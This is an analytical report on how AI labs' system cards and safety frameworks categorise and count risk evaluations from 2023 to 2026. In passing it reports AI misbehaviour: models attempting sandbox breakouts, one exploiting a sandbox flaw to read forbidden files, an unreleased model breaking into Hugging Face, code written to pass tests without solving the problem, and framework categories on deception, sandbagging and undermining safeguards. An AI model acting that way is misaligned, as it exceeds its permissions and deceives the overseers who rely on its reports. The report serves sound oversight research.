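The test is fairly weak evidence about persuasion. The model's median scores at the hardest setting were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, but Claude played the people the model was trying to influence, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive for its higher manipulation threshold. The classification still matters because this is the only capability evaluation of persuasion in the card, and the count for persuasion would fall to zero if a coder put it under autonomy.

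### Attacks that nobody asked for

An AI agent's attack on a system outside its assignment is both a cyber risk and misaligned behavior. Anthropic reports tests for this in the alignment chapter of the Mythos 5.1 card, under "Attempting out-of-scope cyberoffense and related behaviors". Some scenarios gave the model a task it could complete only by breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated computer used for the test. The model sometimes tried to break out but did not succeed.

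No person asked for the attack, so the second tie-break puts this test under misalignment, and it is marked as a propensity test. The coder should note cyber as the second-choice domain so that readers interested in cyber can find the test and recount. The same audit scores "disallowed cyberoffense", the model's willingness to help a user who asks for an attack. If Anthropic reported that as a separate test, it would be a safeguard test under cyber.

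Sometimes a tester comes across such behaviour by accident. One of Anthropic's outside partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. This is a misalignment finding, but it does not show that the partner was testing for misalignment. The count is meant to measure effort, so it should record what testers set out to examine, with unexpected findings listed separately. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face should go in that separate list too.

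### Why biology and chemistry need separate counts

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card covers the biological and chemical domains together in one 11-page section, "Biological and Chemical Capabilities". A reader could easily assume from this that both got serious attention.

The Opus 4.6 card shows how wrong that assumption can be. Chemical risk gets one paragraph, as does radiological and nuclear risk, both under headings on page 169. The biology section starts on the same page and runs for about 12 pages. Anthropic says it ran no specific chemical evaluations in-house because it prioritised biology. If chemical and biological tests were counted together, the combined category would have ten named tests, all of them biological.

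That zero means only that Anthropic reported no chemical test of its own. It says it relies on partners for chemical assessments and monitors for chemical misuse. The American and British government institutes also examined the model for CBRN risks, but Anthropic does not say how much of their work concerned chemistry. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear risks since February 2024 but does not publish the results.

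By September Anthropic was reporting some chemical testing, all of it by human experts. The five automated tests in the same section were all biological. Two chemistry specialists rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero out of four. They disagreed so widely that more testing would probably have been useful.

A coder should classify each test by its description, even if the developer reports it under a joint biological and chemical heading. If every question concerns viruses, the test is biological. If the description is too vague to tell, the test should go in a separate "biological or chemical, unclear" row, because splitting it evenly between the two domains could count chemical testing that never took place.

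### Which choices move the totals most

How one counts the automated behaviour audit affects the domain shares most. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions and scored them on some 60 qualities, from deceiving users to being fun. Several concern other domains, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. Suppose coder A's hypothetical list of 40 tests includes one such audit. If A counted each of the 60 qualities as a separate misalignment test, the share for misalignment would rise from 20% to 68%.

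The sessions can't be divided among the domains either, because the grader scores nearly every session on every quality. The audit should count as one test under misalignment, with the numbers of sessions and qualities in a note. This probably understates the work involved, but if each session counted as a test, the audit would far outnumber all the other tests.

The boundary between AI research and ordinary coding has the next largest effect, since it can add or remove most of the tests in the autonomy domain. Including safeguard tests also has a large effect, especially on cyber. Reassigning CyberGym or a sandbagging check moves a single test, or 2.5 percentage points on a list of 40, which is a small change unless the receiving domain was empty, as persuasion might be.

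Anyone who publishes such a count should give each domain's share both by heading and by fixed coding, at a minimum, with safeguard tests listed separately in both. A third version, which moves every close case to its second-choice domain, takes little extra work once the codes exist. The full list of tests and codes should be included so that a reader who thinks sabotage tests belong under autonomy can move them and see whether the ranking changes.

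## How the official risk categories changed from 2023 to 2026

Most headings in a system card come from the developer's safety framework. When a company revises its framework, it often renames or regroups the headings, so anyone comparing cards across years needs a record of each change and the company's reason for it.

### OpenAI's four categories in 2023

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, and rated the risk in each as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower.

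OpenAI drew the boundaries between the categories partly for convenience. Separate categories let it assign specialists to each risk and design protections against it. But OpenAI also said that some risks overlap and that it had grouped them for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the list short.

Two of these groupings can affect test counts. OpenAI put tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) under persuasion, and tests of self-replication and automated AI research under model autonomy. A 2024 deception test could therefore be counted under persuasion if tests are sorted by heading, although it would usually fall under misalignment in the fixed coding.

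OpenAI defined its persuasion risk levels by the kind of human effort a model could replace. A medium-risk model would write about as persuasively as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. A high-risk model would match "a country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A critical-risk model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

### The April 2025 revision

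The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two lists of risk categories. One list, the "tracked categories," consists of biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI commits to measuring these for each release the framework covers and to publishing the evaluations for major deployments.

OpenAI's "research categories" are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risk. OpenAI thinks they could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. It promises to work on threat models and tests for them, and to share summaries of its findings "where feasible". Moving a risk from the tracked list to the research list therefore ends OpenAI's commitment to test for it at every launch, though OpenAI may still do so.

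OpenAI split model autonomy into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and self-replication. It kept self-improvement on the tracked list because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration of AI research could have severe and possibly irreversible consequences. It considered the threat models for the other two too immature for tracking, and said that its tests for them differ from those for self-improvement.

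OpenAI's 2025 version also dropped the threshold for self-replication. In 2023, a model that could profitably survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal instruction would have reached the critical level, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards lowered the risk. The 2025 version lists making self-replication a tracked category as a potential response.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk for practical reasons. Building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and OpenAI said it could not fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It still tests whether its models refuse high-risk requests about weapons.

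OpenAI kept biology and chemistry in one category, but said in a footnote that it would prioritise biological evaluations, because biological threats are potentially more severe, and use them as indicators for the whole category. It could therefore rate a model "High" in biological and chemical capabilities without running a chemical test.

It is less clear where the deception tests went. OpenAI doesn't explain this separately, but it lists deception as an example of undermining safeguards, along with colluding with oversight models and planting weaknesses in safeguard code. Undermining safeguards is the nearest successor to the old heading. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's own change log because it is incomplete, so tracing a category requires comparing the two versions of the framework directly.

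Cybersecurity kept its name, but its critical threshold changed. To reach it in 2023, a model had to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". The 2025 wording is "in many hardened real-world critical systems", which looks easier to reach.

OpenAI also changed how it tests, in ways that could affect every domain. The 2023 version of its safety framework included a commitment to evaluate models fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the 2025 version no longer requires tests of fine-tuned models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The 2025 version instead has automated evaluations for every covered model and "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. The amount of expert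 work on a domain could fall even if the framework still listed the domain and the number of tests stayed the same.

### The five criteria, applied to persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It gave five criteria that a risk must meet for tracking:

- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
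- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools available in about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to prevent it after the triggering event.

Persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", according to OpenAI, but it did not say which ones they fail.

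It is easy to describe how persuasion could cause harm. A government could use a model to hold millions of tailored conversations before an election, and in 2023 OpenAI raised the danger to elections. Persuasion probably meets the "net new" criterion too. The criterion covers harms that AI makes much cheaper to cause, even old ones like propaganda, and OpenAI worried in 2023 that models could produce persuasive content at almost no cost.

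It is more doubtful that the risk of manipulation can be measured. Researchers can measure how far a conversation changes people's opinions, but the harm from a real campaign also depends on how many people it reaches and how its opponents respond. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn, on condition of anonymity, that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and more "amorphous" than help with weapons or cyberattacks.

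Persuasion has the most trouble with the severity criterion, which OpenAI measures in deaths, grave injuries and money. A manipulated election could do enormous damage without meeting that definition. It might eventually lead to a war or an economic collapse, but such a long chain of events is hard to test for. Persuasion also has trouble with the last criterion, because people tend to change their minds gradually and others have time to answer false claims, although an election result is harder to reverse.

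Persuasion seems to be excluded from OpenAI's framework mainly because of how the company defines severe harm. Test results could not have settled this, because it was a decision about which harms the framework should cover.

OpenAI may also have applied the criteria unevenly. The harm from self-improvement is also indirect, and OpenAI describes it as "potentially irremediable" with "hard-to-predict" consequences. Under a strict reading, OpenAI could have excluded it as speculative. One reason to include it is that an uncontrolled AI system killing thousands of people is easier to imagine than a persuasive chatbot doing so.

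### Objections to dropping persuasion

Under the heading "Persuaded to Not Worry About It", Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools against manipulated content, told them it was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive.

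Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, was more cautious. He thought OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or adding it to its existing rules on how people may use its models. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, because AI's persuasive power there is "still a contested issue".

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems seemed to be "inching up" on them. Her concern had some basis, since OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium risk on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

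The 2023 rules allowed release at medium risk, so the change did not lift a restriction on any of those models. But it removed a possible obstacle for later models, because the 2023 rules barred OpenAI from releasing any model whose persuasion risk was still high after safeguards. No public evidence shows that OpenAI made the change for this reason.

OpenAI answered that many problems with AI persuasion need societal solutions, and that it would handle the rest outside the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists OpenAI's behaviour guidelines for models, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The unnamed researcher also thought that handling malicious persuasion through the terms of service was reasonable.

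This is a fair argument about safeguards, but investigations do not replace capability evaluations. Although an investigation can find a propaganda campaign that uses ChatGPT, it can't show the public how persuasive a new model is before its release. Investigations are also of little help with models that people download and run themselves, such as the two gpt-oss models OpenAI released later in 2025.

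### What the EU and California require

The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, restored manipulation as a risk category. In April 2025 the drafters seemed to be moving away from it, like OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn reported that some Members of the European Parliament were concerned because the draft at the time had made testing for disinformation and damage to democracy voluntary.

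Under the final Code, from July 2025, providers whose general-purpose models are subject to the AI Act's "systemic risk" rules must assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A company that follows the Code must therefore assess manipulation even if it does not fit the company's own criteria.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law covers models that give expert-level help with CBRN weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developer or user. It does not list manipulation separately.

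OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new framework uses the four categories from the EU Code. It puts nuclear and radiological risks back in one category with biological and chemical risks. Its loss of control category combines self-improvement, deception, autonomy and unauthorised action, which the Preparedness Framework divides among one tracked category and several research categories.

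The definition of severe harm is also much broader than the Preparedness Framework's. It includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In its new framework, OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. The upper two tiers for cyber and CBRN closely match the High and Critical thresholds in the earlier Preparedness Framework. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory.

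Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI says it is at an early stage of developing an approach, and that monitoring after release may suit many of these risks better than testing before release. It made nearly the same argument in 2025 for dropping persuasion. OpenAI has now brought the subject back, but has not promised any particular pre-deployment evaluation for it.

### Google DeepMind's additions

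Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework began in May 2024 with four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Its thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment to its risk categories, meaning the danger that an AI system deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. The new thresholds concerned "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out that deceiving people would serve its goals. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) later described this approach as exploratory. Although the worry was about what a model might choose to do, the thresholds depended on what it was able to do, so the company's work on deception took the form of capability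 evaluations.

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. It applies to models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. OpenAI had dropped persuasion five months earlier because it failed the company's criteria for a risk category. Google DeepMind's definition covers only a severe form of persuasion, so it is narrower than OpenAI's old category, which started with content no more persuasive than a low-quality article.

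In the same version, Google DeepMind extended its treatment of misalignment by adding protocols for models that could speed up AI research to a potentially destabilising degree. A test of AI research ability can now inform a judgement about misalignment. Flynn and colleagues point out that models with this ability could be dangerous even if nobody misuses them, because they might act without direction and companies will probably build them into their own AI development. Google DeepMind therefore extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of such models.

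In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds within some domains, to detect less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI's similarly named "tracked categories" are the domains themselves.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's main framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, required stronger protections for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy. Its examples of misuse included biological weapons and cyberattacks.

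In October 2024 Anthropic set separate thresholds for CBRN weapons and for automated AI research. It turned general autonomy into a checkpoint that would prompt more evaluation but not automatically require stronger protections. It set no threshold for cyber operations, which became a capability to keep investigating. Anthropic also acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but considered them too poorly understood to justify a commitment.

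Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its later system cards use different categories. The thresholds it applied to Claude Opus 4.7 cover known and novel chemical or biological weapons, with no mention of nuclear or radiological ones. In the Mythos 5.1 card, autonomy includes the threat from misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, so the heading now covers much more than self-replication or automated research. A count by heading could show autonomy growing only because the category became broader.

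Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California's law. It covers cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, and sorts abilities into tiers. This gave cyber risk a formal scale, whereas the 2024 policy had set no threshold for it.

The harmful-manipulation tiers that Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1 probably also have a legal origin, most likely the EU Code. The evidence is indirect. The Code requires providers to assess manipulation, whereas California's law does not list it and Anthropic had declined to make commitments on persuasion in its own policy. Anthropic's compliance framework also uses the term "tiers". Anthropic may instead have decided independently that the risk had become serious enough to track.

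### Table of category changes

"None" in the third column means the developer had no separate category for the risk before the change. OpenAI's 2026 rows concern its legal framework, which exists alongside the Preparedness Framework.

| Date | Developer | Old category | New category | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Catastrophic misuse | CBRN weapons; cyber operations under investigation | Cyber needed further study before a threshold |
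| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Autonomy | Automated AI research; general autonomy as a checkpoint | General autonomy should prompt more evaluation first |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind | None | Deceptive alignment | A system might deliberately undermine human control |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | CBRN | Biological and chemical (tracked); nuclear and radiological (research) | Nuclear risk needs classified study and faces physical barriers |
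| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Model autonomy: AI research | AI self-improvement (tracked) | Distinct, net new and potentially irremediable risk |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Model autonomy: replication | Autonomous replication and adaptation (research) | Threat model not mature enough |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Model autonomy: long independent work | Long-range autonomy (research) | Threat model not mature enough |
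| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | None | Sandbagging (research) | Could make safety tests invalid |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion: deception | Undermining safeguards (research), the closest match | Could weaken protections against tracked risks |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion: all other parts | Removed; usage rules and investigations | Does not fit the five criteria |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind | None | Harmful manipulation | Puts its research on manipulation into practice |
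| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind | Deceptive alignment | Misalignment protocols added for AI research abilities | Capable models may act without direction |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | CBRN weapons | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons | Part of a general rewrite |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | None since April 2025 | Harmful manipulation, without tiers | Legal compliance |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Self-improvement and several research categories | Loss of control | Legal compliance |
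| May 2026 | OpenAI | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological | CBRN | Legal compliance |
| By Sep 2026 | Anthropic | None | Harmful manipulation, with tiers | Probably legal compliance (inferred) |

Some old tests can't be matched to a new category from the table alone. A test listed under "model autonomy" in a 2024 card might belong to any of three later categories, and only the test's description shows which. For broad categories like this, checking the original card is safer than applying the new name to every test under the old one.

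### How the frameworks compare

Outsiders can use OpenAI's five criteria to see roughly why nuclear risk and persuasion stopped being tracked categories, and to dispute the decision. But OpenAI did not publish a score for each risk on each criterion, so outsiders can't check whether persuasion nearly qualified or whether self-improvement only narrowly did.

The number of domains is a weak basis for comparing companies. OpenAI has three if only its tracked categories count, eight if its research categories are included, and four in its legal framework. A company with one broad category for loss of control may test as many things as another with separate categories for sandbagging, replication and sabotage. It matters more whether a company explains its exclusions, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it considered a risk and rejected it or never considered it.

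### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company said the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the change to the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model and to OpenAI's finding that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

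OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a critical level. Astra seems to have reached that level before any such update. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 version.

OpenAI had apparently still not released a new version by the end of November. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence the company should have before continuing a training run, and OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), from 18 November, describes protections for three stages: research, use by employees and public release. For now, the April 2025 categories are still the right ones for reading OpenAI's system cards.

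The eventual replacement may depend less on risk domains. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed shared industry thresholds for general capability. The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and would let developers pass the first threshold only if people could still monitor their models effectively. The monitoring tests would fit under misalignment in the fixed coding, but a perplexity score would fit none of the six domains.

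## Counting the tests in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system cards have detailed, numbered sections, so most of the counting can be done from the contents page. The count covers five cards: Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Mythos Preview (April 2026), Opus 5 (July 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Mythos is Anthropic's most capable line of models, and Opus is the next most capable.

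The page counts for the Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview cards come from corrected versions. After Opus 4.5 launched, Anthropic added a paragraph on alignment to its card and a section on a web-browsing benchmark, which is outside the six domains. In the Mythos Preview card, it removed a quotation and fixed some wording. These changes don't alter any domain's length by more than a page.

### The first full alignment assessment

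Anthropic published its first full alignment assessment in May 2025, in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. This is the 29-page assessment that the Future of Life Institute counted.

Earlier cards had narrower checks instead. For Claude 2, in July 2023, Anthropic measured honesty partly with questions that invite people to repeat common misconceptions. In the Claude 3 card, from March 2024, the tests for catastrophic risk covered self-replication, biology and cyber. The card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, came closer to a study of misalignment. Anthropic checked whether the model's written reasoning reflected what it had relied on, and described the model's tendency to write code that passed the tests without solving the general problem.

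### Pages in each domain

Each percentage is one domain's share of the pages in the risk domains. "Influence" is Anthropic's word for the category labeled "persuasion" in the fixed coding.

| Card | Chemical and biological | Autonomy | Cyber | Influence | Alignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 14 (17%) | 11 (13%) | 8 (10%) | 0 | 49 (60%) | 82 |
| Opus 4.6 | 14 (13%) | 13 (13%) | 9 (9%) | 0 | 68 (65%) | 104 |
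| Mythos Preview | 13 (10%) | 14 (11%) | 7 (6%) | 1 (1%) | 91 (72%) | 126 |
| Opus 5 | 12 (15%) | 5 (6%) | 16 (21%) | 1 (1%) | 44 (56%) | 78 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 16 (17%) | 9 (10%) | 14 (15%) | 2 (2%) | 52 (56%) | 93 |

For Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the alignment figure includes a three-page "alignment risk update" from another chapter. The table excludes the separate documents Anthropic wrote on alignment risk for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

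Alignment has more than twice as many pages as any other domain in all five cards. Its share rose until April 2026 and then fell to slightly below where it started.

The other shares changed partly because the alignment chapter grew and shrank. Chemical and biological testing fell from 17% to 10% of the pages between November and April, though the section was only one page shorter.

Starting with Mythos Preview, Anthropic also moved honesty, which covers problems such as factual errors, into the alignment chapter. The two older cards have a separate honesty chapter, of six and seven pages. With those pages included, their alignment chapters would have had 55 and 75 pages, and the rise to 91 pages for Mythos Preview would have been smaller.

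A shorter section in the Opus 5 card is weak evidence that Anthropic as a whole had lost interest in a risk domain. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model already on general release. Some of the most expensive tests were therefore less urgent for Opus 5 than for Mythos Preview, which was a large step up from earlier models.

Counts of pages and named tests don't show how often Anthropic repeated its work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions of the model from different points in training, including helpful-only ones, and used the highest score among them. Three teams tested for dangerous capabilities: one for biology, one for cyber, and a new one called Takeoff Intel. The Frontier Red Team had done this work alone for Opus 4.5. Separate teams may mean more staff, but Anthropic gives no headcounts.

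### Why model welfare is separate

Anthropic's cards also contain a growing amount of work on model welfare, the question of whether the model has experiences or interests that matter morally. The table excludes this work because the six domains concern harm that a model might do or help somebody do, not harm that might be done to the model.

Model welfare takes up four pages of the system card for Opus 4.5, eight for Opus 4.6, 39 for Mythos Preview, 29 for Opus 5 and 27 for Mythos 5.1. In the Mythos Preview card, that is more than the chemical, biological, autonomy and cyber sections combined. Anthropic interviewed that model about its circumstances, looked for signs of emotion inside it, and published assessments by an outside research group, Eleos AI Research, and by a clinical psychiatrist.

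Leaving welfare out has a large effect on the shares. Adding it to the Mythos 5.1 total as a seventh domain would lower alignment's share from 56% to 43%, and counting it as alignment would raise that share to 66%. Welfare is easy to miscount as alignment in the Opus 4.5 card, because Anthropic put the welfare assessment inside the alignment chapter.

### Biology: uplift trials, experts and automated tasks

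In biology, Anthropic combines automated tasks, red-teaming by specialists and uplift trials. Opus 4.6 had two uplift trials, one on creative biology and one on virology protocols. Anthropic describes these trials in about three pages of the system card and six automated tests in about seven pages.

The trials seem to have mattered more than their length suggests. Participants who used Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those who used earlier models, but their remaining errors would still have made their protocols fail. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the next threshold, but that this was less clear than it would like.

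Part of the difficulty was the threshold itself, which concerned raising a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of such programmes, partly because the information is restricted. More tests of virology knowledge would not have improved that understanding much.

For Opus 5, Anthropic lists only automated biological tests. It says it may leave out "high-effort forms of investigation like uplift trials" for models that do not push the frontier, since the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. This seems a sensible use of specialists' time. The biology section is only one page shorter than the one for Mythos Preview, which had expert red-teaming and two uplift trials, but the hours of expert work probably fell much more.

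By September the section had grown to 16 pages. Five of them describe one automated test, in which Mythos 5.1 had to model and design RNA sequences. All the human-run chemical and biological evaluations together take up two pages. The same RNA test takes up five of the 12 pages for Opus 5.

### Autonomy: from research tasks to acceleration measures

Most of the autonomy tests in the two older cards are research tasks, such as speeding up low-level code for AI chips ("kernels"), forecasting a time series, writing a compiler and training a simulated four-legged robot. Anthropic describes each task in about a page.

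Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores above which these tasks could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability, so Anthropic also relied on a survey of 18 heavy users among its staff. None of them thought the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher.

Anthropic surveyed 16 colleagues for Opus 4.6 and got the same result, though some thought the model could already do the job with powerful enough software around it. Anthropic had some evidence for this view, since an experimental setup more than doubled the model's performance on the kernels task compared with the standard one. The survey took little effort and fills about one page, but it did more to settle the decision than the eight pages of tasks that follow it.

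Coverage of the research tasks then shrank to two pages in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic gave more space to examples of the model's mistakes, chosen to show how it falls short of the company's own researchers, and to an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index is Anthropic's version of one by the research organisation Epoch AI. Producing it took analysis, but Anthropic would have done much of the underlying testing anyway.

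These measures are meant to show whether AI is speeding up AI research. Under its rewritten policy, Anthropic asks whether a model could compress two years of progress into one, and a score on a compiler task is little evidence either way. The September card has an internal measure called CoBench, other measures of acceleration, the index, and external testing by METR. It has no section for the old research tasks or the staff survey.

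Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated", that Anthropic was "going on vibes", and that there was no sign of a fix. This is a little harsh, since the acceleration measures fit the threshold better than the old tasks did. But they depend on internal company data, so they are harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark score. The page count probably fell from 14 in April to nine in September because Anthropic dropped a set of tests that had become too easy and replaced it with something weaker.

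### Cyber: from puzzles to working exploits

A system card can report many cyber tests in little space. In the Opus 4 card, from May 2025, Anthropic reported on 58 hacking challenges in five groups, 39 more from a public collection called Cybench, and three simulated networks, for a total of 100 items in a few pages. A biological uplift trial might take up the same space but count as one item, even with dozens of participants.

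The cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have the same five groups of tests: attacking websites, breaking encryption, exploiting flaws in compiled programs, working out what a program does without its source code, and attacking networks.

Anthropic dropped the groups in April, when it gave cyber its own chapter because of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. It kept Cybench and CyberGym and added a test on Firefox 147. For Opus 5 it reported five capability tests, several of which concern exploits (working attacks built from a known flaw).

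Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities, but Anthropic found it substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them. That gap helps explain why Opus 5 got looser protections than Mythos-class models in at least one respect. It may look for flaws in source code for any user.

The cyber section grew from nine pages for Opus 4.6 to 16 for Opus 5 and 14 for Mythos 5.1, the largest proportional increase of any domain except influence. Safeguard tests account for much of the increase, taking up six pages in the July card and seven in the September card.

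| Card | Cyber pages | Of which safeguard tests | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Mythos Preview | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Opus 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 14 | 7 | 7 |

Excluding the pages on safeguards, cyber coverage has stayed about the same length throughout. The growth in cyber pages probably still reflects real work, since the older cards have no sections on the robustness of cyber filters. But at least for Mythos 5.1, it is not evidence that Anthropic now does more to test its models' cyber capabilities.

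The newest cyber test would count as one named test, but it has 18 times as many items as the whole Opus 4 puzzle collection. Anthropic used it to check whether Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, could rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%.

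### Influence campaigns: one test in two pages

The Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards have no section on influence or persuasion. The simulated influence campaign first appeared in April, on one page of the Mythos Preview appendix, with other tests of malicious use. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups to test for risks including harmful manipulation, but the card has no section on what they found about it.

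Since July the test has appeared in the main text, in the chapter on agentic safety. Opus 5's helpful-only version was still well below what it would need to run an operation by itself. Mythos 5.1 came close to the maximum score less than six weeks later, and Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 between the two. So the test seems to distinguish between models, even though another model plays the people being influenced.

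Two pages out of 93 is a small share for a risk that Anthropic assesses against formal tiers. The campaign lasting several simulated weeks is a single test, though arguably a more serious one than some that take up more space. None of the five cards has a section on a trial of persuasion with human participants.

### Alignment: audits, training data and model internals

The alignment chapter covers the widest range of work. Its core is the automated behaviour audit, which took up ten pages in the Opus 4.5 card and 11, 12, 16 and 18 pages in the four cards since. The audit section grew even when the chapter as a whole got shorter.

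Anthropic also reviews records of what the model did during training, looking for cases where it cheated on a task, lied about the result or showed that it was thinking about how it would be graded. This review takes up one page of the system card for Opus 4.6 and seven pages of the one for Mythos 5.1.

Studies of model internals are much more uneven. Researchers in these studies examine the activity inside the model instead of its answers, for example to see whether it has recognised a test without mentioning it.

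For Mythos Preview, this work fills 32 pages, about a third of the chapter. Early versions of the model had occasionally taken destructive or reckless actions, and Anthropic examined the model's internals to investigate why. The equivalent sections are five pages long for Opus 5 and four for Mythos 5.1. These shorter sections account for more than half of the difference in length between the April and July chapters.

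Without more evidence, it is unclear whether those 27 missing pages reflect less work. Anthropic may have done fewer studies once the first Mythos model was no longer new, or it may have done as many and described them more briefly or published them elsewhere.

Most of the rest of the Opus 4.6 chapter consists of short investigations of particular behaviours. Anthropic spent 22 pages on nine of them, covering behaviours such as sudden switches of language, willingness to take part in junk science, and deference to governments when the conversation is in the local language. Some investigations began because staff had noticed something odd, so the length of this part depends on how many odd behaviours a model shows.

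Some important alignment work takes up few pages. Before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. Anthropic describes the review in two pages, only one more than its test of whether models favour other Claude models.

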